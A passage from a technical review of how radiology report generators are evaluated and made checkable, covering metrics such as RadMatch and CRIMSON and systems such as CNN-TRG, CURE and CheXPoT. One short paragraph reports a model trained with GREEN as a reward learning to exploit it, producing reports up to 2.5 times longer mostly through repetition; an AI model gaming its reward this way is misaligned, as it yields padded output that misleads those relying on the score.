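In 2023, Feiyang Yu and colleagues published ReXVal, a dataset in which six radiologists counted the errors in 200 reports, four for each of 50 X-ray exams. They also built RadCliQ, which combines BLEU and three other metrics to predict the radiologists' error count. *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) made RadCliQ the main score of a public leaderboard for report generators.

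Yu's finding that BLEU and RadGraph F1 agreed best with the radiologists seemed to contradict the survey. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *RadRef*: comparing reports on different patients mixes the quality of the report with the difficulty of the case. Across all of ReXVal, report length alone correlates with error count at a Kendall's τ of 0.546, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

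Schwartz and colleagues therefore compared only reports on the same X-ray and checked how often each metric gave a higher score to the one with fewer errors. BLEU-4 did so in 45.1% of pairs and ROUGE-L in 50.2%, no better than chance. RadGraph F1 did so in 65.3%, and CheXbert F1, which uses a newer version of the CheXpert labels, in only 59.3%. These results support the survey's claim that word overlap is a poor guide to correctness, but comparing labels was only a little better.

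ReXVal is a hard test for BLEU in one respect. Its candidate reports are real reports on other patients, which Yu's team selected because they scored highly on one of four metrics, including BLEU. The candidate selected for its high BLEU score will therefore tend to score higher on BLEU than the others, whatever its errors.

### Language models as judges

The metrics that agree best with radiologists use a large language model to compare the two reports. GREEN, from 2024, uses the model to find and count clinically significant errors, and identified the better report in 73.9% of the same-X-ray pairs. *CRIMSON*, by Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), presents a metric of the same name that reached 76.9%. The metric weights each abnormal finding by its consequences: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it is not urgent but should change treatment, 0.25 if it matters little and 0 if it is expected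 at the patient's age. A report that mentions no abnormality scores 0 unless the patient is healthy, so the fixed report from the 2020 experiment would also score 0 for sick patients.

Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 test cases with three chest radiologists. CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all 30, GREEN in 10, BLEU in 4 and ROUGE-L in 2. The cases test the principles that guided CRIMSON's design, so its perfect score is less informative than the other metrics' poor scores.

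In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) object that CRIMSON leaves out normal findings. If a doctor orders a scan to rule out a clot in the lung, a report that omits "no pulmonary embolism" does not answer the doctor's question. The RadMatch metric lists the normal and abnormal findings in each report, matches them, and records every error so that a person can check it. On ReXVal, its error counts agreed with the radiologists' at τ = 0.79, close to the 0.81 agreement between experts.

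In a separate check of 60 exams, radiologists confirmed 93.6% of the errors that RadMatch counted, but only 75 of the 100 that it classified as clinically significant. Radiologists also disagree with each other about significance. On a new set of CT reports, two readers agreed at τ = 0.69 on the total number of errors but at only 0.40 on the number of significant ones. A metric that weights errors by severity therefore depends on a standard that experts do not agree on.

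Asking the same language model for an error count in a single step worked about as well as RadMatch's elaborate procedure, with τ = 0.81 on ReXVal. But RadMatch's procedure lets a radiologist trace each penalty to a pair of findings.

Messina and colleagues had hoped that a good correctness metric could also serve as a reward in training. However, a model can learn to exploit the metric. Corbière and colleagues cite an earlier project that used GREEN as a reward and produced reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly because of repetition.

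### Testing on generated reports

A metric that agrees with experts on ReXVal may not agree with them on the output of real systems, because no system generated ReXVal's reports. In *RadEval*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) released a common toolkit for computing the metrics and a set of expert annotations with over 450 clinically significant errors. The reports in that set come from three generators. On this set, RadMatch's agreement with the experts fell to 0.52, and no earlier metric reached half of that. *RadOT-Eval* (2026) used a smaller expert-annotated set, RadEvalX, with 100 generated reports for IU X-ray.

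Schwartz and colleagues had two radiologists independently mark false and missing findings in 100 generated reports. On false findings, CRIMSON's ranking agreed with each radiologist's in about 76% of pairs of reports. On missing findings, most metrics agreed with the first radiologist in 60% to 64% of pairs, but with the second hardly more often than chance. GREEN did no better than BLEU-4 on missing findings. The paired reports were for different patients, so differences in case difficulty may have obscured the results.

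Another limitation of all metrics that need a reference is that they don't penalize a system for leaving out a finding the radiologist also missed. RadRef, proposed by Schwartz and colleagues, avoids this by checking the report against the image. A vision-language model estimates how likely each of 69 findings is, and the report gains or loses points depending on whether it agrees with those estimates. On ReXVal, RadRef worked about as well as GREEN, with 73.1%. But the model can also misread the X-ray, and RadRef doesn't check which side a finding is on or how severe it is.

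Corbière and colleagues also repeated the group's 2020 experiment with RadMatch instead of BLEU. They gave every patient in a dataset the same normal report and counted its significant errors. On MIMIC-CXR, this report had 2.53 per patient, and only three of ten chest X-ray models did significantly better, the best with 2.08. In CT, the model was significantly worse than the fixed report in 38 of 41 tests. Some of the findings that RadMatch counted as invented may be real but left out by the radiologist. However, on two of the CT datasets, between 43% and 69% of these findings would have to be real, or otherwise not count as errors, for even the most favourable result to match the fixed report.

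Experts still evaluate new systems on few exams. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) includes clinicians' annotations of 22 exams and calls for a proper reader study before anyone makes clinical claims. That study would need at least two radiologists who do not know which system wrote each report, and rules set in advance for settling their disagreements.

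## Can a system be built so that a radiologist can check its report?

Until such reader studies exist, the radiologist who signs a draft report has to catch its errors. Parra's group has built several systems that could make this easier. The early ones link each sentence to one classifier decision, and the latest links each sentence to a region of the X-ray.

### One decision, one sentence

CNN-TRG, a 2021 template system by Pino and colleagues, has the simplest design. A convolutional network, DenseNet-121, classifies each of 13 abnormalities as present or absent in a frontal X-ray, and each result selects one of two fixed sentences. The group limited the system to the findings section because an impression may depend on information that is not in the image.

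In the paper's worked example, the network found only an enlarged heart. The report therefore begins "The heart is enlarged" and continues with eleven sentences that rule out other problems, from consolidation to fracture. The radiologist had written that the heart was mildly enlarged and that the left half of the diaphragm was raised. Someone checking the draft can trace its first sentence to a single output of the network and look at a Grad-CAM heatmap for that output alone. But the draft cannot describe the enlargement as mild, because no template gives severity or location, and it cannot include the raised diaphragm, which is not among the 13 abnormalities.

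The group compared CNN-TRG with its own encoder-decoder and with a baseline that copies the report of the most similar training image.

| Dataset | System | CheXpert F1 | Precision | Recall | MIRQI F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU X-ray | Most similar image | 0.145 | 0.150 | 0.144 | 0.497 |
| IU X-ray | Encoder-decoder | 0.140 | 0.159 | 0.148 | 0.484 |
| IU X-ray | CNN-TRG | 0.239 | 0.225 | 0.357 | 0.529 |
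| MIMIC-CXR | Most similar image | 0.320 | 0.325 | 0.319 | 0.635 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Encoder-decoder | 0.308 | 0.378 | 0.297 | 0.644 |
| MIMIC-CXR | CNN-TRG | 0.428 | 0.381 | 0.531 | 0.668 |

On MIMIC-CXR, CNN-TRG found many more of the abnormalities than the encoder-decoder did, but its precision was no better. Averaged over the labels, about 62% of its positive statements did not match the radiologist's report. A radiologist could trace each of these false alarms to its source but would still have to dismiss them one by one.

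The score also favours CNN-TRG because the group used CheXpert labels both to train the network and to score its reports. On MIRQI, which uses a different set of abnormalities, the advantage is smaller, with scores of 0.668 and 0.644.

Pino and colleagues call the text generation "fully transparent", and the step from labels to sentences is transparent. But all the medical judgement happens before that step, in the same network that the encoder-decoder uses to read the image. A radiologist can see which decision produced a sentence, but not why the network made it. The evaluation included no ratings by radiologists, so it doesn't show whether this traceability helps anyone find mistakes.

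A second set of templates made the reports read more naturally. For instance, when the network finds none of the lung abnormalities, "The lungs are clear" replaces the separate sentences denying each one. This rewording raised BLEU on IU X-ray and left CheXpert F1 unchanged. It also makes a report slightly harder to check, because one sentence depends on several decisions.

### From labels to topics and facts

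Thirteen labels cover only part of what radiologists write. *Two-stage Conditional Chest X-ray Radiology Report Generation*, by Messina, Cañete and colleagues (2022), instead used 97 topics found by searching real reports for text patterns. Some are diseases, such as fibrosis, and others are general, such as bones. One network uses the image, the patient's history and an estimate of the CheXpert labels to select topics. A second network writes a short passage on each topic, word by word. In one example, the topic "bones" produced a passage about wear and possible old injury at the left shoulder joint, which no CNN-TRG template could express.

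The drawback is that the text can now disagree with the classification. To see how often it does, the group gave the second network the CheXpert labels as topics, so that it had to write one of two fixed sentences for each. They compared those sentences with the labels that the model's image encoder predicted. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, ranged from 0.70 to 0.81 across versions of the model. The text usually matched the classification, whereas in CNN-TRG it always does.

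The best version using CheXpert labels as topics reached a CheXpert F1 of 0.477 on MIMIC-CXR, above CNN-TRG's 0.428. The gain was again in recall, which rose to 0.693, while precision was 0.392. With topics chosen automatically from the 97, F1 was 0.448, but the reports covered more medical terms. When the researchers took the topics from the radiologist's own report, F1 rose as high as 0.623. Much of the difficulty is therefore in choosing what to write about, although topics taken from that report also reveal part of the correct answer.

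Messina and colleagues noticed that their closest competitors on this score, including CNN-TRG, had also trained on CheXpert labels, and suggested that this was key to scoring well. That strengthens the suspicion that CNN-TRG's lead came partly from training for what the score measures. Messina and colleagues also acknowledged that radiologists had not thoroughly evaluated the reports.

In 2024 the group returned to templates for RRG24, a shared task with a hidden test set of 1,063 findings sections. Loch and colleagues chose templates for transparency, citing Cynthia Rudin's argument for using models that are interpretable by design rather than explaining opaque ones with heatmaps. Their system is only partly interpretable, because the classifier behind the templates is still opaque.

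One of the two template teams rebuilt CNN-TRG and tried four sets of sentences with the same classifier. RadGraph F1, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 13.08 with the plainest set to 19.42 with the best, which was the entry that placed seventh. CheXbert F1 stayed between 27 and 29. Loch and colleagues attribute part of the gain in RadGraph F1 to words such as "left" and "right" in the new sentences. But the classifier cannot locate abnormalities, so the location words that raised the score had no basis in the image. A radiologist who tried to trace "left" back to a decision by the classifier would not find one.

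The other team's network takes an image and a short statement, such as "Pneumonia seen". It weights the parts of the image by their relevance to the statement, then answers yes or no. Where a dataset had boxes around abnormalities, the team trained the weights to match them, so each answer came with a map of the relevant areas. With templates, this system scored 18.41. When the team used a language model to turn the template text into freer prose, the best score was 14.74, and they advise against this step. They also had no clear way to turn good classifications and locations into a good report.

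The 2025 mammography framework of Godoy and colleagues enhances the contrast of the image and generates text with an encoder-decoder trained on Spanish radiology reports. A separate tool extracts the clinical concepts from the text so that the researchers can measure precision automatically. They intend the output as evidence and suggestions for a radiologist to validate. But an encoder-decoder provides no fixed link between a sentence and a decision, so the radiologist has to validate the draft by comparing it with the mammogram.

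### How CURE ties text to places

CURE, the group's 2026 system, links text to places in the image. Messina and colleagues started with MedGemma-4B, a vision-language model from Google that can write reports but not mark locations, and trained it on three tasks. In phrase grounding, the model receives a phrase and gives the coordinates of a box around what the phrase describes. In grounded report generation, it writes a whole report with boxes after the findings. In anatomy-grounded report generation, it receives the name of a region, such as "left clavicle" (collarbone), and locates it, describes it, or both.

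The third task uses Chest ImaGenome, a dataset that links regions in MIMIC-CXR images to boxes and to sentences from the reports. It yields 12.9 million possible training examples. The other two tasks have far less data. MS-CXR contributes 815 phrases, and PadChest-GR contributes about 12,000 examples. PadChest-GR is a bilingual dataset that Castro and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Its 4,555 reports come with boxes for the findings, which fall under 155 labels.

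If training draws examples at random from this pool, Chest ImaGenome drowns out the rest. When the group tried it, the model never learned to put boxes in a full report. CURE therefore uses a curriculum, a rule that gives more training time to whatever the model does badly. It scores each data source i by

sᵢ = α × IoUᵢ + (1 − α) × CXRFEScoreᵢ.

CXRFEScore, the group's fact-by-fact metric, measures the text. IoU (intersection over union) measures the boxes: it is the area that the predicted and correct boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half score 1/3. The weight α is 0.8 when a task involves both boxes and text. The error is eᵢ = 1 − sᵢ, and the share of training examples from source i becomes

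pᵢ = eᵢ / Σⱼ eⱼ.

If two sources score 0.6 and 0.2, their errors are 0.4 and 0.8, so the weaker source supplies two thirds of the examples. The same rule sets the balance between regions or types of finding within most of the datasets.

Training took 9,000 steps, about 45 hours on one graphics processor. The model trained only on Chest ImaGenome for the first 3,000 steps and on all sources equally for the next 3,000. Messina and colleagues then measured its errors and used them to set each source's share for the last 3,000. This was the only time they adjusted the final model's mix in response to errors. They have released the code and the trained model.

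### Better boxes, mixed text

The main comparison is with MAIRA-2, the model that invented a collarbone fracture in the paper's opening example. All figures are mean IoU.

| Task | Dataset | MAIRA-2 | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a phrase | MS-CXR | 0.495 | 0.552 |
| Locate a phrase | PadChest-GR | 0.280 | 0.453 |
| Locate a phrase | VinDr-CXR | 0.161 | 0.243 |
| Boxes in a full report | PadChest-GR | 0.256 | 0.265 |
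| Boxes in a full report | VinDr-CXR | 0.217 | 0.262 |
| Locate a named region | Chest ImaGenome | 0.249 | 0.601 |

CURE locates phrases better than MAIRA-2 on every dataset, including VinDr-CXR, which was not in either model's training data. The largest gain is on named regions, a task that CURE was trained on and MAIRA-2 was not. In full reports on PadChest-GR, the difference is smaller than the margin of error. A mean of 0.265 also implies that many boxes are loose or misplaced, so a radiologist could not rely on them to show the exact location.

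The curriculum accounted for little of this. A version that gave every dataset equal weight for the last 6,000 steps scored 0.263 on PadChest-GR reports, and on MS-CXR phrases it did slightly better than CURE (0.557). Increasing the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, mattered much more. Making it ten times higher raised the IoU for named regions from 0.486 to 0.601.

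The abstract also claims an 18.6% reduction in hallucinations, meaning invented findings. This claim is based on six regions, with 300 images each. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared each description with the radiologist's full report. MAIRA-2's descriptions included an invented abnormality in 26.5% of cases and CURE's in 8.8%, a difference of 17.7 percentage points. The two collarbones account for the whole difference. The rate there was about 60% for MAIRA-2 and 1% for CURE. Across the other four regions, the average was 9.3% for MAIRA-2 and 12.7% for CURE.

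The supplement extends the test to all 38 regions for which the training data has text.

| Share of descriptions that | MAIRA-2 | CURE |
|---|---|---|
| invent an abnormality | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| report a real abnormality | 3.6% | 17.8% |
| invent a medical device | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| report a real medical device | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| contradict the radiologist's report | 17.5% | 20.2% |
| agree fully with the radiologist's report | 9.3% | 43.2% |

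CURE is clearly more informative than MAIRA-2, but it does not hallucinate less. MAIRA-2 often just repeats the name of the region because the researchers used its phrase-grounding mode, which does not require a description. As a result, it makes few errors but also reports few correct findings.

CURE's mistakes are also concentrated in certain regions. It invented an abnormality in 66% of its descriptions of the right middle lung zone, 61% for the left, and 65% for the aortic arch. Some of these abnormalities may be real, because the test counts any finding that the radiologist's report does not support as invented. Messina and colleagues suggest that MAIRA-2 reports nonexistent fractures because reports in its training data tended to mention collarbones when they were broken. The same explanation may apply to CURE, as radiologists have little reason to single out the middle of a lung unless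 they see something there.

### Does grounding improve the report?

Adding boxes changes what a model writes, sometimes for the worse. Messina and colleagues ran MAIRA-2 on 3,155 MIMIC-CXR images with and without grounding. With boxes, its reports contained fewer false alarms but missed more disease. Precision on CheXbert labels rose from 0.578 to 0.639, while recall fell from 0.533 to 0.397. CXRFEScore rose from 0.576 to 0.603, but CheXbert F1 fell from 0.554 to 0.489.

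CURE lets the user choose between these errors by changing how many regions it describes. Precision was 0.639 and recall 0.339 with nine regions, 0.446 and 0.749 with 29, and 0.408 and 0.770 with 38. Describing 29 regions and adding a grounded report gave a CheXbert F1 of 0.415 averaged over labels, about the same as CXRMate-RRG24, the winner of a recent report generation competition, which scored 0.414. CXRMate-RRG24 had a much higher RadGraph F1 (0.255 compared with 0.176), though its developers had used that metric as a training reward.

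On PadChest-GR, MAIRA-2 wrote better text than CURE, with a CXRFEScore of 0.616 against 0.574, though it had also trained on a private collection that included 69,000 grounded reports. But CURE's development shows a conflict between writing accurate text and locating findings accurately. On VinDr-CXR, an earlier version with the low learning rate had a CheXbert F1 of 0.626 for its text and an IoU of 0.217 for its localization. The final version raised the IoU to 0.262, while the F1 fell to 0.505.

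### Where to look, or why the model wrote it?

The CURE model generates box coordinates as part of its text, and training rewards it for matching the boxes in the dataset. Nothing in this procedure makes the description depend on the pixels inside the box. Between the model's first and last versions, IoU for named regions rose from 0.380 to 0.601, but CheXbert F1 for the descriptions rose only from 0.517 to 0.529. If the descriptions relied on what was in the boxes, better boxes would probably have improved them more.

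In one of the paper's examples, the box and the description don't match. Asked to locate and describe the left collarbone, CURE drew a reasonable box around it but then described a breathing tube ending 4 cm above the point where the windpipe divides. The patient did have a tube, and the researchers count the answer as a success because MAIRA-2 had reported a fracture that wasn't there. But the windpipe runs down the middle of the chest, and the box begins well to one side. A radiologist who looked only inside the box would probably not find the end of the tube.

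In another example, CURE described "continued enlargement" of the heart compared with an earlier study, although it had received only one image. The radiologist also reported that the enlargement was unchanged, so the sentence happened to be right, but a box on the current X-ray could not confirm a comparison with an earlier one.

A direct test would be to cover the boxed area and see whether the sentence changes. This applies the consistency test from the group's survey to boxes. Until a model passes it, it is safest to treat a box as a suggestion of where to look.

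That is still useful, and boxes around regions can help a radiologist check that a finding is absent, which boxes around abnormalities cannot. CURE can mark the collarbone and state that it shows no acute abnormality. The radiologist then has a list of places to inspect instead of a general statement that nothing is wrong, but checking 29 or 38 boxes could take longer than reading the X-ray unaided.

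### Checking a finished report

*CheXPoT* (Guo, Ansari and Youssef, 2026) uses a second model to check the finished report instead of asking the report generator to show its evidence. A language model splits the report into claims, such as "there is a pleural effusion". A separate DenseNet-121 marks 14 labels as present or absent in the image and gives each a point taken from a Grad-CAM map. Another language model writes a short program that looks up each claim in the resulting table, and a final step rewrites the report to remove what the table does not support. The process takes about nine seconds and costs less than one US cent per report.

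On 4,145 images, this raised the CheXbert F1 of MedGemma's reports from 0.230 to 0.494, counting all labels together. Much of the gain came from healthy patients, whose label, "No finding", makes up 3,210 of the 5,852 positive labels. Recall for that label rose from 0.145 to 0.672. Averaged over the 14 labels, F1 rose only from 0.122 to 0.185. As with CNN-TRG, the classifier was trained on the same kind of label used to score the reports.

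For serious conditions, the effect is fewer false reports but more missed cases. Judging from the figures Guo and colleagues give, false reports of pneumothorax fell from about 340 to about 30, while correct ones fell from 32 to 15 of the 101 cases. Correct reports of pleural effusion fell from 196 to 99 of 444. Many radiologists would welcome the drop in false pneumothorax reports, but a missed pneumothorax can be dangerous.

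The check on location also has weaknesses. In the paper's example run, eight of the 14 labels, including an enlarged heart, have the same Grad-CAM point, near a corner of the image. The program skipped every question about position, so it tested the claims only against the classifier's labels.

Guo and colleagues consider it an advantage that CheXPoT corrects unsupported claims instead of only flagging them. Flagging would be better for a radiologist who wants to check the draft, because someone who reads only the corrected version cannot know that the original mentioned a pneumothorax and was changed based on the output of a classifier that also makes errors.
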